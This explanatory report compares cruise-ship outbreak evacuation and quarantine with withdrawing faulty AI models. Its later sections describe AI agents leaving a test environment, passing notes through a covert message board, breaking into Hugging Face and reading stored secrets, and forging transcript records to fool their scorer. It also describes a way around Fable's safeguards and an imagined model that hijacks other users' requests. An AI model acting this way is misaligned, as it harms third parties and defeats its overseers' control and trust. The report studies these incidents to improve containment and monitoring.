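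The outbreak ended with 13 cases and three deaths. The deaths all occurred before the ship reached Tenerife. Across 33 countries and territories, 317 high-risk contacts completed quarantine and monitoring, and 336 low-risk contacts monitored themselves for symptoms, according to WHO's final report (2026). High-risk contacts outside the ship included people who had cared for a patient without protective equipment or sat within two rows of a patient on an aircraft. None of the contacts who had never been on the ship caught the virus.

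### What a safe evacuation needs

Evacuees need a place that will accept them and can care for them, just as users leaving a faulty AI model need a fallback. In February 2020, Japan refused entry to another cruise ship, the Westerdam, because of suspected COVID-19 on board. Nakazawa and colleagues report that the ship had no destination until Cambodia agreed to let it dock.

The destination for the Hondius passengers also had to provide intensive care, which the small ship could not. Eighteen US passengers went to a national quarantine unit in Nebraska, or first to specialist hospitals if they needed evaluation (Naqvi, Choi and colleagues, 2026, *Hantavirus Outbreak Caused by Andes Virus Linked to International Cruise Ship Travel*). Even a well-equipped destination takes on some risk. One Dutch hospital had to quarantine 12 staff members who had handled a patient's waste and specimens without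 the proper precautions.

The journey must not expose new people. Before the 18 Americans left Tenerife, officials interviewed them about symptoms and used the answers to decide where each would sit. Their chartered aircraft had equipment for containing infections. In contrast, the woman who flew from Saint Helena had travelled among ordinary passengers, and her two flights alone left US authorities with 60 additional contacts to find, 12 of them high-risk.

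The destination must also quarantine the evacuees, because some of them will be infected without knowing it. The United States flew 329 people home from the Diamond Princess on two chartered aircraft and quarantined almost all of them for another 14 days. *Mechanistic transmission modeling of COVID-19 on the Diamond Princess cruise ship* (Azimi, Keshavarz and colleagues, 2021) reports that at least 57 passengers tested positive after leaving the ship and returning to their home countries.

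A rough calculation shows how much quarantine on arrival matters. Take the 76 people whom Rocklöv and colleagues estimated were incubating COVID-19 on 3 February:

- If they stay on board and each infects 1.78 others, they cause about 135 infections.
- If they go home without quarantine and each infects 2.5 others, they cause 190.
- If they go home and quarantine prevents 90% of that transmission, they cause 19.

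In this example, evacuation without quarantine is worse than confinement, and it also starts new outbreaks in places that had none. The Japanese government's first plan, to let passengers without symptoms leave, was close to evacuation without quarantine. Evacuation with good quarantine on arrival is much better than either.

The example leaves out infections during the journey and treats the ship's quarantine as equally effective throughout. Better conditions on board, such as single cabins for passengers and replacement staff for exposed crew, might bring R on the ship below one, and moving thousands of people could then be the greater risk.

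### Why the Hondius does not settle the question

The Hondius evacuation went well, but Andes virus is unusually easy to contain because it generally needs close and prolonged contact to spread. COVID-19 is harder to contain, partly because many people pass it on without ever having symptoms.

The passengers who left at Saint Helena offer a rough comparison with the Tenerife evacuation, because they travelled for days without quarantine. At least two became ill on land or were already ill when they left the ship, yet health authorities found no infections among the people they met. A less careful evacuation from Tenerife might therefore have ended just as well. WHO takes the absence of further cases as proof that the response interrupted transmission, but van den Berg and colleagues list the effect of quarantine and contact tracing as an open question.

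The good outcome also does not mean that the precautions were unnecessary. Naqvi and colleagues warn that the lack of infections among US contacts does not show there was no risk. In a 2018–2019 outbreak in Argentina, Andes virus spread more readily when patients with high levels of virus attended large social gatherings, and an infected evacuee could have spread it the same way.

Twenty-five crew members stayed on the Hondius as it sailed on to Rotterdam, keeping their distance and staying in their cabins where possible. None of the later cases was among them. With most people gone, the ship had room to keep the rest apart. Evacuating some people may therefore also make confinement safer for those who remain, though 25 people are too few to show how much.

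The slower disease on the Hondius also allowed more time. People left Tenerife 37 days after the first patient fell ill, when doctors knew which virus it was and how long quarantine had to last. That delay would have been far too long on the Diamond Princess, where infections peaked about two weeks after the voyage began, around the time Japan learned of the first case.

Finally, finding places for the 147 people on the Hondius was much easier than finding them for the 3,711 on the Diamond Princess would have been. The US quarantine unit in Nebraska housed all 18 Americans who left the Hondius at Tenerife, while about 440 people from the Diamond Princess came under US repatriation or travel restrictions. To evacuate the Diamond Princess safely in early February 2020, governments would have needed thousands of quarantine places and enough suitable aircraft within days, when doctors had known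 about the disease for little more than a month.

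## How is a deployed model withdrawn, and where do its users go?

A developer that runs a model on its own machines can cut off every user within hours, as Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, did in June 2026. Finding those users a safer alternative is harder. The people who left the Hondius at Tenerife got away from the infected ship, but a service that stops using a faulty model often switches to a closely related one, which may have the same fault.

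### From blocking one user to shutting down

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gave the first full account of how a developer could restrict a model after releasing it. It lists about twenty steps, from blocking a single user to destroying the model. All of them depend on the developer controlling access, so they are largely unenforceable for open-weight models.

The table shows the main steps. What each one stops and leaves running is an inference from how it works.

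| Step | What it stops | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Block certain users | Requests from those accounts | Everyone else's use, and the same people's if they open new accounts |
| Admit only approved users | Requests from everyone else | The model, for approved users and anyone who hijacks their accounts |
| Limit requests per hour | Large-scale use and long agent runs | Any harm that takes only a few requests |
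| Filter outputs | Answers that the filter recognises as dangerous | The underlying ability, for anyone who gets round the filter |
| Limit tools and autonomy | Actions on other computer systems | Harmful text and advice |
| Remove the model from the market | All customers' requests | The developer's own use, and older versions unless it removes them too |
| Cut the power | Every instance in that part of the data centre | Copies of the weights elsewhere |
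| Destroy the weights | Any later use of those files | Copies elsewhere, and derivative models |

Developers can combine these steps. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined incidents, a company raises its hourly limit on requests, and people start building agents that can run for long periods. Some use them to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, such as emergency services. The limit works because this misuse needs long, uninterrupted runs, but it would do little against someone who wants a single dangerous answer, such as the design of a pathogen.

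Only changing or destroying the model can remove the fault. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separate containment, which limits the damage, from remediation, which fixes the cause and may take much longer. They want an extremely high bar for redeploying any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, with outside testers involved if possible.

Since 2023, regulators have paid more attention to testing models and reporting incidents than to withdrawal. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules in several places. The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. California gives them 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. China's emergency guidelines of September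 2025 are closer to an incident plan, with four levels of severity and a "response and rescue" stage.

Zhang and colleagues are more interested in prevention, which they compare to fire-resistant building codes, than in the equivalent of fire escapes, which would include a withdrawal plan. A developer could meet every one of those reporting deadlines and still not know how to move its customers off a model.

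### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans.

According to OpenAI's account, the company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it quickly reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable.

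The rollback went smoothly because OpenAI had an unusually good fallback. The previous version had served the same users a few days earlier, so the company knew how it behaved at full scale. The fault came from the update, so going back removed most of it, and users didn't have to do anything.

Detection was the weaker part. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and its other test results looked good.

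### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either, inside or outside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees.

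Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It posted a status notice about three and a half hours later, which appears in IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also had to stop the models on other companies' machines. It asked Amazon's cloud service to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

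*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Anthropic cut off Americans as well because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Admitting only approved users is a gentler step than full withdrawal, but it requires information the developer must have collected beforehand. The research firm Forrester points out in *Total Recall* that Anthropic's cloud partners and corporate customers would also have had to exclude foreigners.

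The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable refused to review some code for security problems, but it identified several vulnerabilities when the researchers asked it to fix the code instead. In one case it also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

On 26 June, the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos again. Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first because the government had approved its users. Critics called the choice of organisations unfair and opaque, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring general access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls.

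Fable came back with tighter restrictions. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. *Fable's Return and Fallout* mentions users who complained about this and about blocked answers to basic biology questions. Anthropic sends each blocked request to Opus 4.8, a less capable model, which amounts to evacuating one request at a time.

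### What customers did in those weeks

Most customers could go back to what they had used the week before. Forrester thought businesses were unlikely to suffer substantial harm, because few had built Fable into their products in the three days it was available.

Some services failed. Netlify, a web hosting company, offers its customers a gateway to several AI models. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026) records that requests to Fable through this gateway were failing on the morning after the suspension. Netlify's customers lost access to the model even though they had no contract with Anthropic for that service.

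A writer at ServeTheHome, a technology site, had a software project that stopped "in its tracks" because the fallback models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, were much less accurate at it. This is a single anecdote, but it shows the problem with moving users to a weaker model. The people who most need the withdrawn model are often those whose work the older one can't do.

It is unclear whether the move overloaded Opus 4.8. A log from IsDown (2026) shows elevated errors on that model 73 minutes after the suspension notice, as a rush of displaced users would cause. However, the same log shows errors on Opus 4.8 several days earlier, before Fable was released. Anthropic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) records another 42 minutes of errors on 17 June but gives no cause.

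The fallback model, Opus 4.8, also had the supposed fault. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work, Opus 4.8 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable, and so did models from other developers. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Users moved to Opus 4.8 therefore still had access to this ability, so it gave little reason to move them, whether or not it was dangerous.

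The government may instead have worried that someone could extend the technique to reach the abilities that only Fable and Mythos had. In that case, Opus 4.8 would have been a sound fallback. The government's letter to Anthropic gave no details, and Anthropic had an obvious interest in showing that the order was unnecessary, so the evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right.

### What a fallback needs

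Evacuating users from a model is easier than evacuating passengers in one respect, because the computers that ran the withdrawn model are still there and the developer can load another model onto them. Customers who move to a different developer, however, depend on that developer's spare capacity. If four equally large developers each use 80% of their computers, and one stops serving customers who then all move to the other three, those three would need about 107% of the computers they have. At 70% use, they would need 93%, which is just about manageable.

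The firm also needs to be able to redirect its requests to another model. Forrester recommends an abstraction layer, software between a firm's services and the models they use, so that an engineer can switch models by changing a setting instead of rewriting each service. The firm needs a list of every place it uses a model, including the tools it buys from others. It also needs its own copies of its documents, instructions and conversation histories, because records that exist only in the developer's system may be hard to move.

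If the fault is harmful text in an agent's conversation history, copying that history into the new model exposes the new model to the same text. The firm should check the history before copying it, just as countries quarantined arriving passengers in case they carried disease.

Even a well-connected fallback can behave differently from the original. *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* (2026), by the technology advisory firm Gartner, advised companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to its other models. It told them to decide service by service, and to pause work that couldn't tolerate lower quality or different safety behaviour. For services built around Fable's advanced abilities, it suggested returning the work to people. Gartner warned separately that returning to an earlier version from the same developer is rarely sufficient.

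A model from another developer is less likely to have the same fault, but it can have the same weakness. O'Brien and colleagues imagine attackers who use a leaked model to work out prompts that defeat another company's filters. The company withdraws its model, and the industry has to consider whether the same prompts would work on other developers' models. If they did, firms that had evacuated to a competitor would have to move again.

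### A worked example

An imaginary insurer uses one model for three services. The model answers 6,000 customer questions a day, copies details from 4,000 claim forms into a database, and approves or refuses 900 small claims. On a Friday evening the developer withdraws it because it sometimes invents policy terms.

For customer questions, the fallback is an older model from the same family. Switching takes minutes because the older model accepts the same instructions. But if the withdrawn model invented policy terms in 2% of its answers and the older one does so in 1.5%, the number of wrong answers falls only from 120 to 90 a day. An insurer that doesn't know these rates should treat the older model as exposed and quarantine it until tests are complete. During the quarantine, the insurer could let the model answer questions about opening hours and send anything about policy terms to staff.

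For claim forms, the insurer switches to a model from another developer. This one does not invent terms, but the insurer wrote its instructions for the old model, and the new one misreads 5% of forms instead of 1%. If it read all 4,000 forms that arrive each day, it would produce 200 bad records instead of 40. A trial on old forms with known contents would have revealed the problem before the switch. The contract also allows only 3,000 forms a day, so the queue grows by 1,000 a day and reaches 18,000 after 18 days, roughly as long as Fable was away.

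For small claims, the insurer can fall back on the staff who made these decisions before. They don't share the model's flaw, and they don't depend on a developer who could withdraw it. But if each decision takes ten minutes, one person can make 42 in a seven-hour day, so deciding 900 claims in a day takes 22 people. The insurer has kept only eight who know how to do this work. They can decide 336 claims a day, so they have to start with the most urgent and leave the other 564 waiting.

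Gartner recommends ranking services by how critical they are, how much the model does on its own, whether its mistakes can be reversed and how much the service depends on that particular model. Small claims would probably rank first here, since the model decides them alone and a wrong refusal could leave someone without money they need. The insurer could move staff from form-reading checks to claims or borrow people from another office, though it would do better to have planned this before Friday evening.

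### When is quick withdrawal a mistake?

Withdrawal can harm people who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or serious economic damage. This risk grows as models become part of other systems. Their two examples of quick shutdowns were Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which lasted 16 hours, and Meta's science model Galactica, which lasted three days. Fable had also been out for only three days. None of these models was available long enough for many people to depend on it, so we can learn little from them about how hard it would be to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for two years. ChatGPT did have a huge number of users in April 2025, but OpenAI could give them back almost the same model.

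Withdrawing a model can also take a useful tool from people who protect computer systems. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported that more than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the June order. Defenders look for vulnerabilities, as attackers do, and Anthropic argued that they use the abilities in question every day.

A rule for recalling models can also cause too many false alarms. Anthropic said that if a narrow way around the safeguards were enough to justify a recall, no developer could release a new model, because every current safeguard has such gaps. The company benefits from this argument, but a rule that every known model would break doesn't help anyone choose which to withdraw. Frequent false alarms also teach staff to ignore alerts.

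O'Brien and colleagues propose requiring little evidence for mild steps and much more for a shutdown. A calculation with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a real fault would do 100 units of harm a day, and a shutdown would do users 20 units. The shutdown is worthwhile only if the chance that the fault is real is above 20%. A partial limit that prevents 60% of the fault's harm and does users 3 units is worthwhile above 5%, and it is better than a shutdown until the chance reaches about 43%. Above that, the harm that the limit fails to prevent outweighs the extra harm of a shutdown.

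If a good fallback and rehearsed switching reduce the harm from a shutdown from 20 units to 5, the shutdown becomes the best choice at any chance above 5%. Preparation therefore reduces the damage from a withdrawal and makes it reasonable to withdraw a model sooner, on weaker evidence.

Developers also need a way to judge how serious a problem is. After the June withdrawal, Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. Each technique would be scored on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. In the most severe cases, Anthropic says it will start deploying protections as soon as it has confirmed the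 severity.

The commercial cost is harder to remove. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the restrictions on Fable, and later recovered, according to *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users* (2026), a press article reposted on the Link mailing list. A developer that withdraws a model voluntarily takes a similar loss while its competitors keep selling theirs. O'Brien and colleagues suggest common industry standards, so that the more cautious company doesn't lose out. They also want contracts to allow service guarantees to be suspended in emergencies. Otherwise a developer might bring back a dangerous model early to avoid penalties.

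Partial limits work only if the model stays within them. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' imagined incidents, a user asks an instance to develop a universal antiviral drug. To get more computing power, the instance intercepts other users' requests and replaces them with pieces of its own problem. When more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off everyone except essential customers, but about 15% of those customers' requests still get answers to questions they didn't ask.

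The security team realises that something has hacked the system but doesn't yet know it was the model. The chief executive is asleep, and the team's leader shuts the model down completely without waiting for permission. When tests show that the model was responsible, the company leaves it off and doesn't replace it with an older model until it has checked whether that one would do the same.

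## What happened when OpenAI quarantined a model's weights in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI shut down the model mainly responsible and closely related models, and locked away their weights. The main model was an internal research prototype that OpenAI had never deployed, so no customers had to switch to a fallback.

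GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released, also took part. OpenAI was running it in the test without its usual safeguards. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its products stayed available throughout and mentions no action against the released version.

### Why OpenAI quarantined only one of the two models

The prototype and GPT-5.6 Sol were both taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many of its tasks are probably impossible, and agents that got stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95% of the agents in the attack to the prototype and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. These shares depend partly on how many agents of each model were running, so they don't show that GPT-5.6 Sol was less inclined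 to join in.

Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset, so strict isolation would have meant withdrawing this model too. OpenAI relied instead on the safeguards around the released version. After the incident, it measured how often a model attacks systems outside its task and found that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT users get.

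That is a large reduction, but OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested, so the figure may not describe GPT-5.6 Sol. The released version also has filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think these filters would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, though they didn't test this.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the same weights in the test and in the product, so the case for leaving it in service depends on its safeguards. Safeguards can fail, as those on Anthropic's Fable had a month earlier. But withdrawing GPT-5.6 Sol would have disrupted its customers, whereas only a few OpenAI staff used the prototype. The decision is easier to defend as a weighing of harms than as the result of a consistent rule about which models to isolate.

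### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to act before it began to shut down the test on 19 July.

| Date | Sign of trouble | What OpenAI did | Time until it began to shut down ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging messages with others, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the later incident response do not learn of the message board | About eight weeks |
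| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advise that the run doesn't need to stop | 22 days |
| 5 July | After a shared service fails, responders find that someone has taken control of it | Takes the service offline, rebuilds it and resumes tests on 7 July | 14 days |
| 19 July | Another security alert | Investigates, then starts stopping the runs | 5½ hours |

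Artifactory, the service that failed, supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI had intended most agents to work alone, but in May they began using Artifactory as a message board to leave one another notes.

People at OpenAI had seen enough by late May to be suspicious, but the information didn't reach those who needed it. One reason may be that the behaviour didn't clearly belong to either the security team, which looks for vulnerabilities, or the alignment team, which would ask why a model was looking for them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first understood the incident mainly as a security problem and later as misalignment, meaning that the models were pursuing their goals in ways OpenAI didn't intend.

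On 5 July, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the message board. It did not isolate the prototype. Tests resumed on 7 July. Agents regained access to the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

In public-health terms, OpenAI lifted its restrictions too early, as if it had cleaned a ward and then readmitted the same patient without an examination. The prototype had learned in training to look for such channels, and erasing the messages could not remove that tendency from its weights. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs behind the prototype, it found that agents had shared data with one another without permission increasingly often as training went on.

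OpenAI had no equivalent of a symptom-free quarantine period for its agents. The agents regained internet access within about a day of the restart, so even a short, closely watched trial might have revealed the problem.

Hugging Face found the intrusion first. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July, before it knew whose model was responsible. The company says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI got in touch the day after the disclosure, but as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

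Hugging Face also had trouble finding an AI model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events for its investigation. The commercial models it tried refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own machines. OpenAI later gave the company access through its programme for approved cybersecurity users. Hugging Face now advises others to choose and check an open-weight model they can run themselves before an incident. Customers need a fallback for a different purpose when a model is withdrawn, but the preparation is the same.

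On 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face learned that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI disclosed its role the next day.

### How OpenAI locked up the weights

OpenAI's first step was to begin stopping the agents in active ExploitGym runs on 19 July. By the next day, it had blocked new runs. It also initially cut off the research environment's outbound network access.

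By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models and locked the weights. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. If the earlier report was right, it is unclear what was still running by then. The first step may have covered the research projects that staff knew about, and the second may have been a broader order to stop the rest.

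On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, it found and shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which had received little traffic.

OpenAI moved the model family's checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. It also began replacing the encryption keys, to keep out anyone who had obtained an old one. This was a realistic concern because agents had read 956 stored passwords and other secrets from OpenAI's systems on 19 July. New keys don't protect a copy that somebody has already taken along with its old key, but OpenAI did not report any sign that agents had copied the weights.

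OpenAI calls this "quarantining" the weights in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). "Isolation" would be more accurate for the prototype, which OpenAI already knew had failed. "Quarantine" fits the related models better, because OpenAI restricted them before showing that each one had the fault.

OpenAI found the related models by looking for those that shared the prototype's training, rather than those that had contact with it. This is like testing the siblings of someone with an inherited disease, because a related checkpoint may have the same fault even if it never ran during the incident.

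Tracing by descent can miss models that picked up the behaviour in other ways. OpenAI was training several new research models in May and June, and its later review found that agents from more than one model had learned to use improvised channels. These models are more like contacts in the ordinary sense, because they may have learned from the same messages without descending from the prototype. A model trained on the prototype's outputs could also have acquired some of its habits. OpenAI doesn't say whether its term "derivative models" includes models trained this way, and Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether a released model might have been trained on the prototype's outputs.

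Broader restrictions may have covered some of these gaps. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models it meant to deploy and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Many projects involving cybersecurity or Astra, its next model, had to wait until they met a tougher security standard.

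These restrictions resemble a cordon because they applied to projects with no known connection to the prototype. But OpenAI also imposed them because it had concluded that Astra might have dangerous hacking abilities of its own, so it might have paused some of this work even without the incident.

The checkpoint found on 29 July was the equivalent of a missed contact. OpenAI owned the computers and presumably had good records of its own training, yet it found this checkpoint six days after staff had reported the whole family shut down. Low traffic would have made it easy to overlook, and the more copies a developer keeps, the more likely it is to miss one. OpenAI doesn't say what the checkpoint was doing in those six days, but it reports no harm from it.

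The attack on Hugging Face was over by 13 July. Many of the agents' runs had ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face then cut off the rest. Responders ended the activity inside OpenAI's own systems on 19 and 20 July by stopping the runs and removing the agents' access. OpenAI locked the weights after both had ended, so the quarantine could only prevent a recurrence. OpenAI has reported no recurrence from the prototype, but a model that nobody can run would not cause one, so this is little evidence of whether the wider restrictions were necessary.

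Most of the delay came before OpenAI identified the problem. About eight weeks passed between the first signs and the alert on 19 July, and ten days between that alert and the shutdown of the last known checkpoint. Slow testing similarly delayed contact tracing for COVID-19.

### Material that the agents left behind

On 19 July, a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the model was in a separate test run and belonged to the same family as Astra.

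This is like catching a disease from a contaminated surface. The second model did not need to run at the same time as the agents that left the material, or have any contact with them. Quarantining the prototype's weights a week earlier would not have prevented it, because the material was already there.

The comparison is limited because a virus on a door handle changes the person who catches it, who can then infect others, while the second model's weights did not change. The model also had to identify the material as useful and act on it. It may therefore have used the material because of something the two models had in common, such as similar training tasks, rather than because of the material itself. However, OpenAI says the second model had different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour.

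Unlike a virus on a surface, which eventually dies, a file stays usable until someone deletes it or revokes the access it gives. OpenAI therefore had to clean its systems as well as isolate the model, as ports once aired suspect wool. In the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. OpenAI also began to rebuild the affected machines and later removed Artifactory from that research environment.

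Some of the material was on other companies' systems, because the agents had used another organisation's storage account and public websites for sharing text and images. OpenAI arranged to preserve and remove the files in the storage account, and notified the owners of the services where agents had used exposed credentials. It could ask these companies for help but could not inspect their systems as freely as its own.

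OpenAI doesn't say whether it also quarantined the second model. The steps it describes apply to the family of the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, to investigate how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

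Investigators examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined it. Some agents refused, and OpenAI quotes several that called the activity unethical.

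The quarantine kept the investigators from querying the prototype. OpenAI told them that the steps it had taken after the incident also kept its own researchers from using it. The investigators could read what the agents had written, but they couldn't put the prototype in the same situation again and change one detail at a time. For example, they couldn't test whether it would still have joined the attack if every task had been solvable.

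The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce its behaviour. This conflicts with a quarantine that nobody may enter. Medicine resolves a similar conflict with secure laboratories, where researchers can study live viruses such as the one from the Hondius.

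An AI developer could likewise let approved investigators run a quarantined model on computers not connected to any other network. This would carry some risk, particularly with a model that has already escaped from one test environment. But it is still possible because OpenAI encrypted the prototype instead of destroying it.

The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts because many were millions of words or word fragments long, too much for them to read in the time they had. This was a little like asking one of the exposed people to do the contact tracing. The investigators spot-checked the model's work, but Wijk and colleagues say it made errors, tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and might have lied without their noticing.

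The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence. More than 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done, because agents were practising ways to fool the system that scored their test. All the examples the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful forgeries would have been harder to find. The investigators think it unlikely that agents altered the message archive in any important way, but they couldn't rule it out because OpenAI collected the archive on 20 July, a day after agents gained control of the systems that held it.

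Even with access to the prototype, the investigators would not have assessed the quarantine, because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded how that behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards had worked, and whether OpenAI's response was adequate. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, although the investigators say they were able to disclose any removal that was important to their conclusions.

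The security company CrowdStrike helped OpenAI check its main findings, but it was acting as OpenAI's adviser. The public evidence that OpenAI has found and quarantined every copy of the prototype therefore comes from OpenAI.

### OpenAI's new response plan

OpenAI has since changed how it decides to stop a model. Automated monitors now read models' reasoning and actions during training and testing, and page staff at any hour about the most severe alerts. If staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

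On 27 June, the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. The new rule reverses the burden of proof, as quarantine does, by requiring a run to stop unless somebody can show that the alarm is false.

The rule could have made a large difference on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, about 5 am on a Sunday in California, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In between, agents read the stored secrets and gained control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems. OpenAI's timeline puts the first of these steps at 14:43, more than two hours after a 30-minute limit would have expired.

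The rule might also have stopped the run on 27 June. Responders had correctly traced the June alert to agents using Artifactory as a message board, so they could hardly have called it a false positive. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, such as a breach of a critical security boundary. If staff had rated the June alert lower, the run could have continued. The rating system, which OpenAI was still developing in August, therefore matters as much as the time limit.

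The monitors add their own delay. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity being detected, so the two delays together could last an hour. That would have been fast enough at Hugging Face, where the agents took almost 13 hours to get from one machine to broad control of several groups of machines, but more capable agents might be faster.

OpenAI is also specifying which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour, and who may stop a run, isolate systems or approve a restart. This addresses the May failure more directly than the 30-minute rule does, because the people who noticed the agents' messages in May did not lead the response in July.

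OpenAI also wants to make shutdown more automatic. In August, it was working on a system that would page people and end a test if they did not respond, and it aimed to eventually make shutdown fully autonomous for severe problems. On 9 November it announced Control Room, which OpenAI's *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI can now stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. The work also stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

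The automatic stop is probably the more important of these two changes. A faster way to carry out an order would not have helped on 27 June, because nobody gave an order. An automatic stop could have ended the runs on 8 July, three days before agents entered Hugging Face's systems, provided the monitors detected the connection.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI had by then studied the incident closely and used what it learned to make the monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour. A new incident is harder to catch because it may look different.

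*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, agrees that reasonable monitoring would have caught the problem. It objects to OpenAI describing such measures as reducing misalignment, since they treat the symptoms. The objection is fair for monitoring, which can shorten the time before a faulty model is isolated but doesn't make the next model less likely to have the same fault.

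OpenAI is trying to address the cause through training. It plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping safely, and to teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. The first measure has a clear target in the 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

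For now, these commitments are largely voluntary. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Europe's rules may not cover a model that its developer uses only internally. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act cites the incident, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

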